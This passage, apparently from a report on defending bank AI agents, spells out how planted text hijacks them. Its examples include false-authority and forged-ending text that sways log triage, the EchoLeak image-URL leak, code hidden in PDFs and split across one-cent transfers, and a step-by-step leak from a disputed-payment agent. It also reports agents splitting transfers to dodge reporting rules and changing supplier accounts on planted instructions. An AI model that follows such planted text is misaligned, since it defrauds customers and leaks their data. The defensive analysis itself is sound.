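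Bank rules require more than the location check that Meta appears to have relied on. The EU's 2015 payment services directive requires strong customer authentication when a customer accesses a payment account online, starts an electronic payment or does anything else remotely that may carry a risk of fraud. Strong authentication means at least two independent proofs from different categories: something the customer knows (such as a password), has (such as a registered phone) or is (such as a fingerprint). Asking an agent to change the phone number that receives security codes would seem to count as a remote action that may carry a risk of fraud.

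*Requirements towards SCA if association is done based on phone call*, from the EU's banking authority (EBA), quotes a more specific rule that requires strong authentication when a customer is remotely linked to new login credentials or devices. The EBA has confirmed that the rule also applies when a bank replaces the digital token that represents a card in a phone's wallet and ties the new one to a device or user.

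American regulators' joint guidance of 2021 is less prescriptive. According to the Federal Reserve's *Authentication and Access to Financial Institution Services and Systems*, the guidance covers customer call centres and IT help desks, and tells banks to identify which customers and users may need stronger checks. In the FDIC's copy of the text (2024), the users a bank must authenticate include applications and service accounts, which are the logins that programs use. An AI agent would therefore need its own verified identity, but proving that a request came from the bank's agent does not prove that the right customer is talking to it.

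A bank that required two-factor checks for every reset would have stopped the Instagram method as Krebs described it, because the attackers started with little more than a username and a plausible location. Instagram's two-factor authentication worked because the agent could help replace the password but not the second factor. A bank would lose this protection if it let one agent reset the password and register a new phone in the same conversation.

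The hardest case remains the customer who has lost both factors. The bank might ask her to visit a branch, or to photograph her passport and her face. The remote check may not be secure either, since MacRumors reported that Meta asked some users for a selfie and that attackers used AI to get past it. Questions about recent payments are weaker still. A reader in the tvissers thread noted that a fraudster could send a customer a small sum, then use that amount to answer the bank's security question about her latest transaction.

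Software may also fail to enforce a rule on every route to a reset. Meta's system was supposed to reject unfamiliar email addresses, but the attackers found a route where it did not. A bank that adds an agent to its app, website and phone line creates several new routes, each of which needs the check. The safest place for the check is in the system that changes the record, so that no agent can make the change without passing it. Willing recommends "step-up" authentication, in which a logged-in customer must provide further proof when an agent attempts a high-risk action. This makes conversations longer and annoys some customers, which many banks already accept when a customer adds a new payee.

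### Reading one record, reading many and changing one

An attacker who gets an agent to reveal a single customer's record usually uses it to make a fraud against that customer more convincing. Knowing the customer's address, balance and recent payments, the attacker can pose as the bank on the telephone, or as the customer to the bank. The attacker still has to complete the fraud, and a later check that does not depend on the stolen details may stop it.

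Reading many records does the same harm as reading one, but to more people, and it lets the attacker pick out the wealthiest or most vulnerable customers. A bank can replace a stolen password, but not a customer's date of birth or payment history. The scale of the loss depends heavily on what the bank authorises the agent to read. If the agent's access token covers only the logged-in customer, a hijacked conversation exposes only that customer's records, however the attacker words the request. A token that covers all customers could expose as many records as the tool will return. Bulk reading is at least easy to notice, because a service agent rarely has a reason to open thousands of records in an hour.

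Changing a customer's record can do more harm than reading it, because a new phone number or email address may give the attacker lasting control of the account. A change is also harder to spot, since customers update their addresses and phone numbers every day. An attacker who changes one record at a time can still take over many accounts. Meta's figures imply an average of up to 460 takeovers a day over the 44 days before the company noticed, although they probably came in bursts.

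If an agent saves an attacker's email address to a customer's record, it can send the attacker statements and security warnings without exceeding its permissions until somebody notices. *DelegateGuard* (2026) proves that a monitor which checks only an agent's permissions, and not what or how much it sends, cannot prevent a leak to a destination that is both authorised and visible to an outsider. The attacker's address becomes such a destination as soon as it is saved. The bank can reverse the change in seconds, but it may not be able to undo the payments and disclosures that followed.

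## Fraud alerts and case logs as targets

A bank usually raises an alert when it notices a suspicious change to a customer's phone number or a payment that does not fit the customer's habits. The alert may be the bank's last chance to act before the money leaves. A criminal therefore gains a lot by learning what triggered the alert or by getting it closed, and an agent connected to the fraud case log could help with either.

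### From alert to closed case

A scoring model or a detection rule generates each alert. One such rule might flag any account that pays more than five new payees in two days. Someone then triages the alerts, sorting them by urgency. For each case worth pursuing, an analyst gathers records of payments, logins and earlier cases, along with the customer's explanation. The analyst then writes up the findings and decides whether to close the alert as a false alarm, block the account, refund a victim or refer the case to the team that reports to the authorities. That decision often becomes training data for the next scoring model.

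*Detection, Attribution, Narration* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at OCBC, a bank in Singapore, that looks for money mules, people whose accounts receive stolen money and pass it on. Each week a model scores between 20,000 and 30,000 cases. Analysts can investigate only about 100 of them, so the bank raises alerts only for scores above 0.8 out of 1. A language model turns the ten features that most influenced each score into a short explanation, and an analyst makes the decision.

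Other designs give the language model more to do. In *FAA Framework* (2025), it collects evidence on card-fraud alerts and writes the report. In *Explainable AML Triage with LLMs* (Torres, Cheng and Hu, 2026), it recommends what to do with a money-laundering alert, citing the evidence for and against. *Operational Evidence Gaps for LLMs in Fraud Detection and Trust-and-Safety Workflows* (Gabani, 2026) surveys 18 sources on fraud and investigation and finds that most put the language model in a supporting role.

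### What a suspect can write in the file

Besides payment references, a suspect may control a merchant's trading name, a customer's dispute statement, and any receipts or screenshots submitted with it. *Reinforcement Learning of Large Language Models for Interpretable Credit Card Fraud Detection* (2026) also lists customer names, email and shipping addresses, and product descriptions as text that older fraud models process poorly but language models can read. Each of these fields that the agent uses gives a suspect another place to plant text. A dispute statement or supporting document can run to pages, so it can hold far more planted text than a payment reference.

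The bank cannot decide in advance whose text to trust, because any party to a case may be the suspect. In the invented example of the £340 card payment, the shop may be fake, or the customer may be lying when they deny making the purchase.

The planted text can be a false fact instead of a command. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026) gives the example of an agent that splits the cost of a team dinner. A false "Correction" entry in the transaction data changes the total, so the agent sends the intended colleague the wrong amount. In a dispute file, the false fact might be a line on a receipt stating that the bank has already verified the receipt.

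OCBC's design avoids most of this. The language model receives the customer's score and ten calculated features, such as how recent activity compares with the past 180 days, and does not read the customer's messages. A money mule can change those numbers by behaving differently but cannot use them to send text to the model.

### Evasion, poisoning and injection

The Financial Stability Board lists evasion, poisoning and prompt injection as separate attacks, and a fraud team needs a different defence for each.

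In evasion, the criminal changes the behaviour that the bank measures. For example, a money mule who knows that a rule allows five new payees might pay only four. Poisoning can corrupt the records that an agent looks up as well as training data, and it affects how other cases are handled. An indirect prompt injection changes how the language model interprets the case it is reviewing, but does not change the fraud score.

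A better scoring model will not stop an agent from following an instruction hidden in a dispute statement, and a filter that searches for instructions will not detect payments kept just below a limit. One attack can also make another easier. A leaked threshold helps attackers evade detection, and a case that an agent wrongly closes can become poisoned training data.

### What a leaked case log gives away

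The explanations that help an analyst would be just as useful to a money mule. At OCBC, each explanation covers the features that raised a customer's score, so a mule who read it would know what to change. Without it, a criminal has to learn the bank's limits by losing accounts.

The law makes some of this material secret. Banks must tell the authorities about suspected money laundering and many kinds of fraud in a suspicious-activity report, which sets out the transactions, the people involved and the grounds for suspicion. Investigators have traditionally written these reports by hand. *AI Application in Anti-Money Laundering for Sustainable and Transparent Financial Systems* (2025) describes growing research on drafting them with generative AI. An agent that did this would have access to some of the most sensitive text in the bank.

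In the United States, the Bank Secrecy Act forbids a bank and its staff from telling anyone involved in a transaction that the bank has reported it. Treasury rules extend the ban to any information that would reveal that a report exists, but a report alone does not make the underlying payments secret. In the United Kingdom, the Proceeds of Crime Act 2002 makes "tipping off" a crime with a maximum sentence of two years in prison. A person working in a regulated business, such as a bank, commits it by disclosing that someone has made a report, or that an investigation is under way or being considered, if the disclosure is likely to prejudice an investigation and the person knows or suspects this.

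The American ban applies to the bank itself, so it presumably covers a message from the bank's AI agent. The British offence depends on what a person knew or suspected, so it is harder to apply to a message that no employee read.

A bank can normally tell a customer that it has held a payment for checks, but follow-up questions about whether a report exists are riskier. If an agent tells most customers that there is no report and declines to answer the others, those others can infer that a report exists. The agent has to give everyone the same answer, which is much easier to guarantee if it cannot open the reports.

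Blocking access to the reports may not be enough. The features in OCBC's model include dealings with people who are already the subject of suspicious-transaction reports, as Singapore calls them, so an explanation of one customer's score could disclose a report about someone else. This risk is inferred from the list of features, not from a reported leak.

### Tests of models that judge a suspect

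The closest test of whether a suspect's text can change the verdict comes from computer security, where analysts also read records that attackers have partly written. Pandey and Bhujang (2026), in *Poisoning the Watchtower*, generated synthetic logs of traffic to a company's servers and added a short text to one field of each malicious entry. They asked GPT-4o mini, a small and now old OpenAI model, to classify the entries, summarise them or recommend a response. They tested each combination of attack, task and defence on 120 malicious entries.

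The instruction "ignore previous instructions" never got a malicious log entry classified as harmless. Two subtler kinds of text were much more successful. One was written as if by someone in authority, such as a security administrator who had approved the entry. The other imitated the end of the log and then added a verdict of "benign".

| Defence | False authority: malicious entries labelled benign | Forged ending: summaries swayed |
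|---|---|---|
| None | 68% | 96% |
| Fields marked as untrusted data | 15% | 75% |
| Marked fields and a keyword filter | 22% | 27% |
| Marked fields and a fixed set of outputs | 33% | 38% |

Limiting the model to a fixed set of outputs did not help against false authority, probably because the model was already treating the claim as true when it chose a label. The summaries are more worrying for a bank that keeps a human in charge. With no defence, the forged ending almost never produced an explicit "benign" label, but the summary left out the attack, played it down or concluded that no action was needed. An analyst who relied on that summary might close the case, so an agent with no "close alert" tool can still cause a false closure.

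*FinVault* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models as financial agents with tools that changed simulated databases. On compliance and anti-money laundering tasks, attack success rates ranged from 11.5% against Claude Haiku 4.5 to 52.1% against Qwen3-Max. Haiku did worse on this group of tasks than on any other. In one case, a message claimed that the IT department needed a test and asked an agent reviewing international transfers to split 1,000,000 into ten payments. The agent complied, although splitting a transfer is a standard way to avoid reporting rules.

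These figures are a rough guide to the risk in a fraud log, because Yang and colleagues' attackers typed requests directly to the agent instead of planting text in records. The scenario categories are also untidy, with tax planning listed under compliance and suspicious transaction analysis under credit. Developers have since replaced many of the models.

An agent can also misjudge a case even when no one is attacking it. In *Toward Auditable Fraud Detection*, Sharma (2026) tested an agent built on Llama 3.3 70B on 60 synthetic payments that were hard for a scoring model to classify, half of them fraudulent. The agent could look up the payment, the score and the reasons for it, the accounts' connections, and similar past cases. It classified 39 payments correctly, fewer than the 43 classified correctly by labelling every payment with a score of 0.5 or more as fraud.

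The agent and the score disagreed on eight cases, and each time the agent cleared a payment that the score had marked as fraud. Six of the eight payments were fraudulent. The agent explained each decision coherently and never used its option to refer a case to a human. Eight disagreements are too few to show that agents are generally worse than scores, and newer models may do better. But the result does not support the suggestion in *FAA Framework* that agents may be particularly useful for ambiguous alerts. It also shows why a bank should not judge an agent by how convincing its case notes sound.

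Researchers have demonstrated that planted text can sway a model reading synthetic security logs. Blue41 showed with a two-cent transfer that a stranger's text can reach a model at a real bank. A suspect could probably combine the two to get a bank's agent to close a fraud alert. This is an inference, but a strong one, because the mechanism is the same. Gabani found that work on language models for fraud usually lacks adversarial testing and has little coverage of account takeover and card fraud at banks. Publishing details of a live system can help criminals, so a shortage of published attacks would be weak evidence that banks are safe.

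A bank could look for planted text by running a case through the agent twice, once without anything the suspect wrote. If deleting a payment reference changes the recommendation from "close" to "investigate", the recommendation depended too heavily on that reference. Torres and colleagues use a related check. They make small, plausible changes to a case and see whether the recommendation and its reasons change sensibly.

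### When a false closure becomes evidence

An injected instruction can still affect an agent after leaving the context if the agent keeps a memory of notes or past cases that it searches when a new case arrives. The Financial Stability Board uses "memory poisoning" for attacks that influence an agent over time by putting malicious data into its memory.

A fake shop could hide text in a dispute statement that leads an agent to close an alert and record the shop as genuine. When the next victim complains, the agent could find its own note and treat it as the bank's finding, even if the shop supplies no more hidden text. *Co-Investigator AI* (2025) describes a system that also relies on earlier records. It drafts suspicious-activity reports, and one of its agents compares each draft with previously approved narratives. Investigators review the problems this agent raises, but judging from the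 design, a false narrative that had already been approved could make a similar one look normal.

Sharma's results suggest that past cases can strongly influence an agent's decisions. In all eight disagreements, the agent justified clearing the payment by its similarity to a legitimate past case. One of those payments, for 411,566.70 in the simulation's currency, went to an account that had received money from nine senders, and its score indicated fraud. The agent cleared it because the nearest legitimate example was closer than the nearest fraudulent one. If a criminal could get one fraud recorded as legitimate, later frauds that resembled it would have an even closer match among the legitimate cases.

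Training data usually dilutes a single mistake much more. OCBC feeds analysts' decisions back into its scoring model and labels the customers they clear as non-mules. Its training set had 1,680 mules and 496 reviewed non-mules, and the bank added unreviewed customers until non-mules outnumbered mules five to one. Ten false clearances would be about 2% of the reviewed non-mules but only about 0.1% of the roughly 8,400 non-mules in the final set. The bank also takes labels from police seizure orders, which a suspect cannot influence by fooling an agent.

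### Why average accuracy does not limit the loss

Suppose a bank receives 20,000 alerts a day and its agent closes 80% of them. If 0.5% of those 16,000 closures are wrong, the agent misses 80 cases of fraud a day. If 1,000 of the day's alerts are real fraud, the agent misses 8% of the fraud cases even though 99.5% of its closures are correct. The share of correct closures is high because most alerts are false alarms that are easy to close correctly.

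The cost depends on which 80 cases the agent misses. If they are random and the average fraud is worth £300, the bank loses £24,000 a day. Suppose a gang finds wording that reliably gets the agent to close an alert, and uses it on ten accounts, each about to send £50,000 abroad. The agent now wrongly closes 90 alerts instead of 80, which raises its error rate from 0.50% to 0.56% and the bank's daily loss from £24,000 to £524,000.

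If an agent wrongly closes *k* fraud alerts and its errors are unrelated to the amounts involved, the expected loss is *k* times the average fraud. An attacker who can choose which alerts it closes can raise the loss to the sum of the *k* largest frauds in the queue. Measuring the agent's accuracy more precisely does not reduce this maximum loss. Random checks may not reveal the problem quickly. If an attacker caused ten wrong closures, a bank that reviewed 1% of all closures would have only about a 10% chance of checking any of them.

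Capping the value of the alerts an agent may close limits the loss. With a cap of £1,000, ten wrong closures cost at most £10,000. A gang could split its payments into smaller ones, but it would then need at least 500 closures to move £500,000, and each would give the bank another chance to notice.

### What banks gain from using agents

Without an agent, often nobody looks at a case properly. Sharma cites an industry estimate that false alarms take up about 27% of the working hours of teams that fight financial crime. An agent that gathers the evidence beforehand gives analysts with long queues more time for the cases that matter.

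At OCBC, analysts confirmed 61% of alerts as mules under the bank's old rules and 89% under the new system, even though monthly alerts rose from 211 to 302. That implies an increase from about 129 confirmed mules a month to about 269. The scoring model probably accounts for most of the improvement, because it chooses the alerts and the language model only explains them. Analysts reported that the explanations made alerts easier to work through.

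An agent could also read some of the thousands of cases that score too low for an analyst to open. If it can raise alerts but not close them, a suspect who manipulates it can usually do no more than stop it from flagging a case that nobody would have read anyway. Letting it close alerts saves more staff time, but a suspect could then persuade it to dismiss a case that an analyst would have read. The Financial Stability Board wants firms to set clear, risk-based triggers for when an agent must ask a human for approval, according to The Express Tribune's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI* (2026). For an agent that closes fraud alerts, sensible triggers would include a large payment and a decision based mainly on the suspect's own statements.

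## Email as a way in for attackers and a way out for data

Anyone with an email account can plant text in a bank's inbox by sending a message, which can be long and costs nothing to send. Planting text in a fraud case log is harder, because a suspect has to make a payment, open a dispute or run a shop. Email can also carry data out of the bank to any address in the world. An agent that can both read and send email therefore gives an outsider a way to reach the model and receive whatever it finds.

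An attack by email does not depend on anyone making a mistake. In *LivePI* (2026), a benchmark of attacks on working agents, the user only has to ask the agent to check the five most recent emails and reply.

### Three conditions for data theft

*The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) identifies three capabilities that together make data theft possible: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate with the outside world. If an agent has all three, an attacker can write text that makes it fetch private data and send it out. In one of Willison's examples, an attacker emails an assistant, asking it to forward its owner's password-reset messages to a new address and then delete them. At a bank, a few such emails could give the attacker an employee's login.

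An agent can leak data without an email tool. Willison treats any tool as a way out for data if it can make a web request, load an image or show the user a link to click. The connector itself can also leak data, as one email package did when it secretly copied messages to an outsider.

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns the idea into a design rule. Until models can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have no more than two of three properties in a session:

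- it can process untrustworthy inputs;
- it can access sensitive systems or private data;
- it can change state or communicate externally.

Changing state means altering something outside the conversation, such as a customer's record. A session lasts until the software clears the context. An agent that needs all three properties should work only under supervision, for example with a human approving its actions.

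The disputed-payment agent has all three. Meta suggests removing untrusted content from an email agent by letting it read only messages from trusted senders, such as close friends, but a bank can't choose who complains to it. Without private data, the agent could explain the refund policy but could not find the £340 payment, and it could still send strangers' text to customers from the bank's address. Willison, posting as simonw (2025), welcomed Meta's rule in *New prompt injection papers* because it covers more than theft, but he soon objected in a discussion of the post that an agent that reads untrusted input and can change state may do harm even without private data.

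A bank gives up the least by restricting the agent's ability to send data out. The agent could email only approved addresses, or save a draft for an employee to send. Meta also allows an agent to change its permissions partway through a session, as long as the change blocks the attack. The disputed-payment agent could lose permission to send email as soon as it accessed a customer's account.

Removing any one condition stops an agent from leaking private data to an attacker, but only if the condition is actually gone. An agent that cannot send anything can still give an employee a false summary, however, and Meta states that its rule does not cover misinformation in an agent's answers. It is also easy to overlook a way for the agent to send data out, as Microsoft found in 2025.

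### EchoLeak: data theft without an email tool

Microsoft 365 Copilot is an assistant that answers employees' questions using their emails and files. It could not send email on its own. Researchers at Aim Security nevertheless found a way to make it leak data, which they called EchoLeak. Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, reconstructed the path from public accounts:

1. The attacker emailed an employee. The text read like a normal work request to a person, so Microsoft's injection filter let it through.
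2. The employee later asked Copilot a question about work. Copilot searched for relevant material and retrieved the attacker's email along with internal information.
3. The model followed the instructions in the email. It added an image to its answer and wrote confidential details into the image's web address. Microsoft's output filter removed most external links but missed this one.
4. The program displaying the answer tried to load the image automatically. It accepted images only from approved sites, but one of those was a Microsoft Teams service that would fetch other addresses on request.
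5. The Teams service requested the image from the attacker's server, and the confidential details arrived as part of the address.

The employee didn't click anything and saw at most a broken image. A bank that had checked only Copilot's list of tools would have found no way for it to send data out. The list of tools is still a good first guide to an agent's risk, but the bank also has to check what the program displaying the agent's answers will load.

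Aim Security reported the flaw in January 2025, and Microsoft fixed it on its own servers in May, before either company published details. According to Reddy and Gujral, Microsoft began stripping incoming external content of the kind of links and images used in the attack. It also reportedly gave customers options to keep external messages out of Copilot's answers. Microsoft said nobody had exploited the flaw in a real attack, according to SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration*. Microsoft rated its severity 9.3 out of 10, while the US government's vulnerability database listed it at 7.5.

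*Trust No AI* (2024) describes a Copilot flaw, which Microsoft fixed in July 2024, where a phishing email led Copilot to collect inbox data and hide it in a link. The user had to click that link, whereas the later EchoLeak attack needed no click. Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first known case of prompt injection taking data from a live product, but that claim is too broad given the earlier Copilot flaw.

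*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes a later, similar flaw called ShadowLeak, in which a crafted email made ChatGPT's research agent search a connected Gmail inbox and visit a web address containing what it found. The request came from the provider's servers, so a company watching its own network might not have seen it. Microsoft's 2026 vulnerability records include two more flaws that could disclose information through Copilot, *CVE-2026-26129 M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* and CVE-2026-42824. Microsoft has fixed both, and neither entry identifies email as the route.

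### LLMail-Inject: a public competition

EchoLeak succeeded because every step worked. In *LLMail-Inject*, Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues (2025) measured how often attackers get every step to work. They built a simulated email assistant and invited the public to attack it between December 2024 and April 2025, and 839 participants made 461,640 attempts.

Each attempt was a single email, and participants could try as often as they liked. A simulated user then asked the assistant to summarise recent messages or answer a question about a project. An attempt succeeded if the email reached the model, got past the defences and made the assistant send a specified message to a specified address without the user requesting it. At the hardest level, the message also had to contain a profit forecast from another email in the inbox. Participants knew how the defences worked and received feedback on every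 attempt, but could not see the assistant's answers.

The first phase used two models, Microsoft's Phi-3 and OpenAI's GPT-4o mini. Most attempts failed partway:

| Stage reached in the first phase | Attempts |
|---|---|
| Submitted | 371,000 |
| Retrieved for the model | 362,000 |
| Not detected | 180,000 |
| Assistant called its email tool | 7,200 |
| Correct address | 6,100 |
| Correct address and content | 3,000 |

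Fewer than 1% of the attacks succeeded completely. Wording that evaded detection also tended to work less well on the assistant, which called the email tool for about 4% of undetected attacks and 19% of detected ones.

The 1% is the success rate for a single attempt, so it understates the risk from an attacker who can keep trying. At the hardest level against GPT-4o mini, 60% of the teams that faced a text-based filter eventually beat it, and 32% got past a second language model that judged each email. When the organisers combined all the defences, 17% of teams succeeded. Across all levels, successful teams made an average of 89 attempts before they first beat the text-based filter and 506 before they beat the judge model.

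For the second phase, the organisers strengthened the defences and blocked paraphrases of earlier attacks. Nobody then beat the full combination on GPT-4o mini, but the organisers had changed so much at once that they could not tell which change helped most. Other defences that looked good have failed against stronger attacks. *The Attacker Moves Second*, an October 2025 paper with 14 authors, describes attacks that broke 12 published defences, most of them with success rates above 90%, according to the same simonw newsletter.

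Abdelnabi and colleagues also replayed attacks from the competition on models that had not been part of it. The attacks worked 58% of the time on GPT-4o and 22.8% on GPT-5 with extended reasoning. They then had a language model write 500 new attacks based on the techniques that had worked. Of these, 18% succeeded against GPT-5.4 mini and 2% against GPT-5.2. Newer models resist better, although nobody revised the 500 attacks after they failed, as a real attacker would.

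Attacks are hard to filter out of email because legitimate messages are also full of instructions. The competition's text filters caught only 60% to 68% of the first-phase attacks that had triggered the email tool. In *Prompt Injection Detection for Email Agents Through Attack Chain Modeling*, Hashmi, Patel and Yin (2026) trained a detector on attack data from the competition and another benchmark. It made the opposite error, flagging 65.2% of a set of harmless texts containing suspicious words. Adding similar harmless texts to its training data reduced that to 0.6%, with only a small loss in its ability to detect attacks on the other benchmark.

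The detectors also did much worse on later attacks. On a scale where 1 means no missed attacks and no false alarms, a detector scored 0.527 at predicting which emails in a random sample of the competition data would trigger the email tool. When it was trained on the first phase and tested on the second, it scored 0.077. A bank that tests a filter on last year's attacks could likewise overestimate how well it will catch new ones.

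### How instructions change what an agent trusts

A bank's agent also receives ordinary phishing emails, written to fool people. In *The System Prompt Is the Attack Surface*, Litvak (2026) tested how a company's standing instructions to its email agent affect whether the agent blocks such emails. Litvak ran 11 models with 10 sets of instructions on 2,000 synthetic emails, half of which were phishing messages containing real malicious links.

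GPT-4o mini let through under 1% of the phishing emails when its instructions prioritized security, and 97% when they prioritized efficiency. With the security-first instructions, the models on average let through 7% of phishing emails but blocked 57% of legitimate ones, a rate few banks could accept for a complaints inbox.

More specific instructions improved detection, but attackers can get around them. When Litvak told models to check whether the sender's domain (the part of the address after the @) matched the domain of the link in the message, GPT-4o mini caught 93.7% of phishing and blocked only 3.8% of legitimate mail. An attacker can pass this check by registering a domain for about $10 a year and using it for both the address and the link. On 73 emails built this way, the same model with the same instructions caught 30.1%. Where models explained why they had let such an email through,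 98% of the explanations were consistent with the models having correctly found that the domains matched and trusted the email for that reason.

The low false-alarm rate was also fragile, because nearly all the legitimate emails in the test had matching domains. GPT-4o mini blocked 72 of 100 harmless emails in a separate set that linked to other companies' sites, as many real emails do.

Litvak then told the models that they could block an email despite matching domains if something else looked wrong. GPT-4o mini now caught 76.7% of the 73 difficult emails and blocked 8.2% of legitimate mail. With the same instructions, Claude Haiku 4.5 blocked 67.6% of legitimate mail. A bank that changes its agent's model therefore has to retest its instructions. These models are old, but a newer one also couldn't tell from an email's text when the sender's domain was registered. Software can look up that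 date.

### What sender authentication proves

Email systems have a stronger check of the sender's domain than a model's judgement. It rests on three standards:

- SPF (Sender Policy Framework) lets the owner of a domain publish which servers may send its email.
- DKIM (DomainKeys Identified Mail) adds a digital signature from a domain, which shows that nobody has altered the signed parts of the message since.
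- DMARC (Domain-based Message Authentication, Reporting and Conformance) requires the domain in the visible "From" line to match one that passed SPF or DKIM. The owner can ask receiving systems to reject messages that fail.

The disputed-payment agent needs these checks because it uses the sender's address to find the customer's record. Without them, a stranger could lead the agent to that record by putting the customer's address in the "From" line. The checks protect the customer only if her email provider has set them up and the bank acts when a message fails them.

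DMARC checks whether a message came from a system that the domain's owner authorised, but not who wrote the message or whether it is true. A criminal can register a domain and set up SPF, DKIM and DMARC for it, so that messages from it pass. Messages from a thief who has broken into a customer's mailbox also pass, because they come from the customer's real account.

An honest sender can deliver hostile text too. If a customer forwards her bank a reply from a shop, the message passes authentication because she really sent it, even though it contains the shop's words. The signature covers any quoted text as it stood when she sent the message, but it cannot show that the quotation is genuine. Attackers can therefore still use the forged earlier messages that Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian found so effective against email assistants.

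### Altered payment details

In business email compromise, a criminal uses a real or imitated business address to have a payment sent to a new account. In *Taming AI Agents with seL4*, Alhindi (2026) tested this fraud on a simulated company's payments team of five agents. One agent read suppliers' emails, others checked invoices, approved payments and made them, and a coordinator kept the list of suppliers' bank accounts.

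The test email came from a supplier's usual address, as if a thief had taken over the mailbox. It contained a genuine invoice, new bank account details and a note asking any AI assistant to update the records. In 23 of 40 runs, the agents passed the note along until it reached the coordinator. In seven, the coordinator changed the supplier's account, and in one of those seven it also replaced two other suppliers' accounts. No money went to the attacker, because the team had approved each invoice with the old account details before the change. The next payment to the supplier would have gone to the new account.

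Each of the five agents complied with the Rule of Two on its own. The agent that read email had no access to private records and could not change anything. But it passed text to agents that could read those records and make changes, so the team as a whole had all three properties. Alhindi's test for a team is whether untrusted text and private data can both reach an agent able to act. A bank that splits the disputed-payment agent into a reader, an investigator and a writer would have to apply that test to all three together.

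Alhindi fixed the problem by replacing the email-reading agent with a conventional program that extracted only the invoice number, order number, total and supplier. The note then reached no agent in 40 runs. The test used only GPT-4o mini and one attack email, so the seven-in-40 result is weak evidence about newer models. The fix does not depend on the model, but it suits invoices better than complaints. A bank could extract the amount and date of a disputed payment this way, but some software still has to read the customer's description of what happened.

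Comparing the email with other records also helps. In *ClawSafety* (2026), an agent received a trusted sender's email containing a fraudulent routing number, which identifies the bank receiving a transfer. The agent compared the email with five other files, found that all five contradicted it and flagged a likely business email compromise. The attack worked only after the testers planted the false number in five separate places. This check can fail if an attacker alters the records, so a bank should compare new payment details with records that the sender cannot edit.

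### An attack on the disputed-payment agent

Suppose the electronics shop in the invented example is fake, and its owner wants to know more about the customer and what the bank suspects. The agent has its original four tools, and "send email" accepts any address.

1. The customer asks the shop about the £340 payment. The shop's reply contains text intended for her bank's agent. The attacker has not yet touched the bank.
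2. She forwards the reply to the bank with her complaint. Her message passes SPF, DKIM and DMARC. The shop's text crosses the boundary between the outside world and the bank, carried by someone the bank has reason to trust.
3. The software places the email in the agent's context, and the model treats part of the shop's text as an instruction. This crosses the boundary between data and instructions.
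4. The model calls "read account" and receives the customer's contact details and three months of transactions. The task requires this, so a permissions check finds nothing wrong. Private data now sits in the same context as the attacker's text.
5. The model calls "search case log" and receives the open alert and the analyst's note about two similar complaints. Material from a fraud investigation has now crossed into a context that its suspect can influence.
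6. The model calls "send email" with the shop's address and includes what it has found. The data crosses the boundary between the bank and the outside world.
7. The model sends the customer a normal reply, so she has no reason to suspect anything.

The agent used each tool within its permissions. The first clear sign of an attack is the address in step 6. Hashmi and colleagues found this stage much easier to predict than earlier ones. When they trained their model on the competition's first phase and tested it on the second, it scored 0.939 at predicting whether a call to the email tool would use the attacker's address, but only 0.053 at predicting whether an undetected email would trigger a call. But about 84% of the calls in the first phase used the attacker's address, so a program that always predicted that address would have scored about 0.91.

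A bank can compare the address with the one on the customer's record before the message leaves, so it does not need to predict the address. That limit on sending would stop step 6 but not the reply in step 7, which would go to the address on record. If the customer were the fraudster and the shop were honest, a reply that mentioned the analyst's note would tell the suspect about the investigation.

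## Attacking the software and suppliers around the model

Checking the recipient of every outgoing email would stop the disputed-payment agent from writing to the fake shop. It would not help if the connector added a second recipient after the check, as one email connector did in 2025. An attacker who controls the connector, or any of several other parts of the system, doesn't have to trick the model.

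### Where an attacker can get in

| Part | What it does for the agent | What an attacker can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Display | Shows the model's answer in the bank's app or website | Run code in the customer's session, if the page treats the answer as code |
| Connector | Carries requests to another system | Read, copy or change whatever passes through |
| Access token | Opens the other system without a password | Use that system directly until somebody cancels the token |
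| Shared service account | Gives several programs one login | Reach everything that any of those programs can reach |
| Add-on package | Supplies ready-made code, such as a connector | Deliver harmful code as a routine update |
| Database | Holds the records the agent looks up | Plant text for the agent, or steal passwords that people have left in the records |
| Other agents | Do part of the work | Pass planted text to an agent with more authority |

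These parts overlap. A connector may be a package that a stranger wrote and may present an access token for a service account. Sharing one account between several agents saves work, but the receiving system then logs only the account's name, so the bank may be unable to tell which agent made a request. It also can't block one agent without blocking the others.

Other agents can belong to the bank, as in Alhindi's simulated payments team, or to an attacker. In September, Crosman reported that banks were preparing for agents that work together and act quickly (*Banks batten down the hatches for rogue AI agent swarms*, 2026).

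### A bank chatbot that displayed live code

Positive Security found a flaw in the new AI chatbot at its business bank, which it did not name. The chatbot could look up customer data and take actions such as adding a payee.

Web pages use HTML, which combines text with markup that controls how the browser displays it. Markup can also make the browser run code. If a site inserts a stranger's text into a page unchanged, the browser may run part of it as though the site's owner had written it. Security staff call this cross-site scripting. Like SQL injection, it can be reliably prevented. The site encodes special characters, such as angle brackets, so that the browser shows them as ordinary text.

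The bank's chat page did not do this consistently. Positive Security's tester asked the chatbot to add a payee whose name contained the markup for an image, and the page tried to display the image. Something blocked the best-known way of attaching code to an image, but a less common way worked. The tester had code running in the bank's web application within two minutes of starting to use the chatbot.

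The tester then built a longer attack, in which the code loaded a larger program from an outside server, used the customer's login to request their email address from the bank, and sent the address out. The bank had not set a content security policy, which tells a browser where a page may load code from. Positive Security concluded that multi-factor authentication was the only remaining barrier to emptying the account, though it did not try to move any money.

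So far the tester had attacked only their own session. To attack a customer this way, a criminal would have had to persuade them to paste a strange request into the chat. Positive Security then tried two ways to deliver the attack through data that a customer might give the chatbot anyway.

The tester hid the code in a PDF invoice as white text on a white background. The code ran when a user uploaded the invoice and asked the chatbot to add the payee named in it. The hidden text also asked the chatbot to repeat the payee's full name so that the user could verify it. A blunt command addressed to the "Banking AI Agent" was more likely to trigger the bank's safeguards than this request.

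Euro transfers do not allow angle brackets in payment references, so code placed in one would be very unlikely to run on an ordinary banking page. The tester replaced the forbidden characters with abbreviations, split the code between two one-cent transfers, and included an instruction to join the parts and decode them. The model did so, and the page ran the resulting code.

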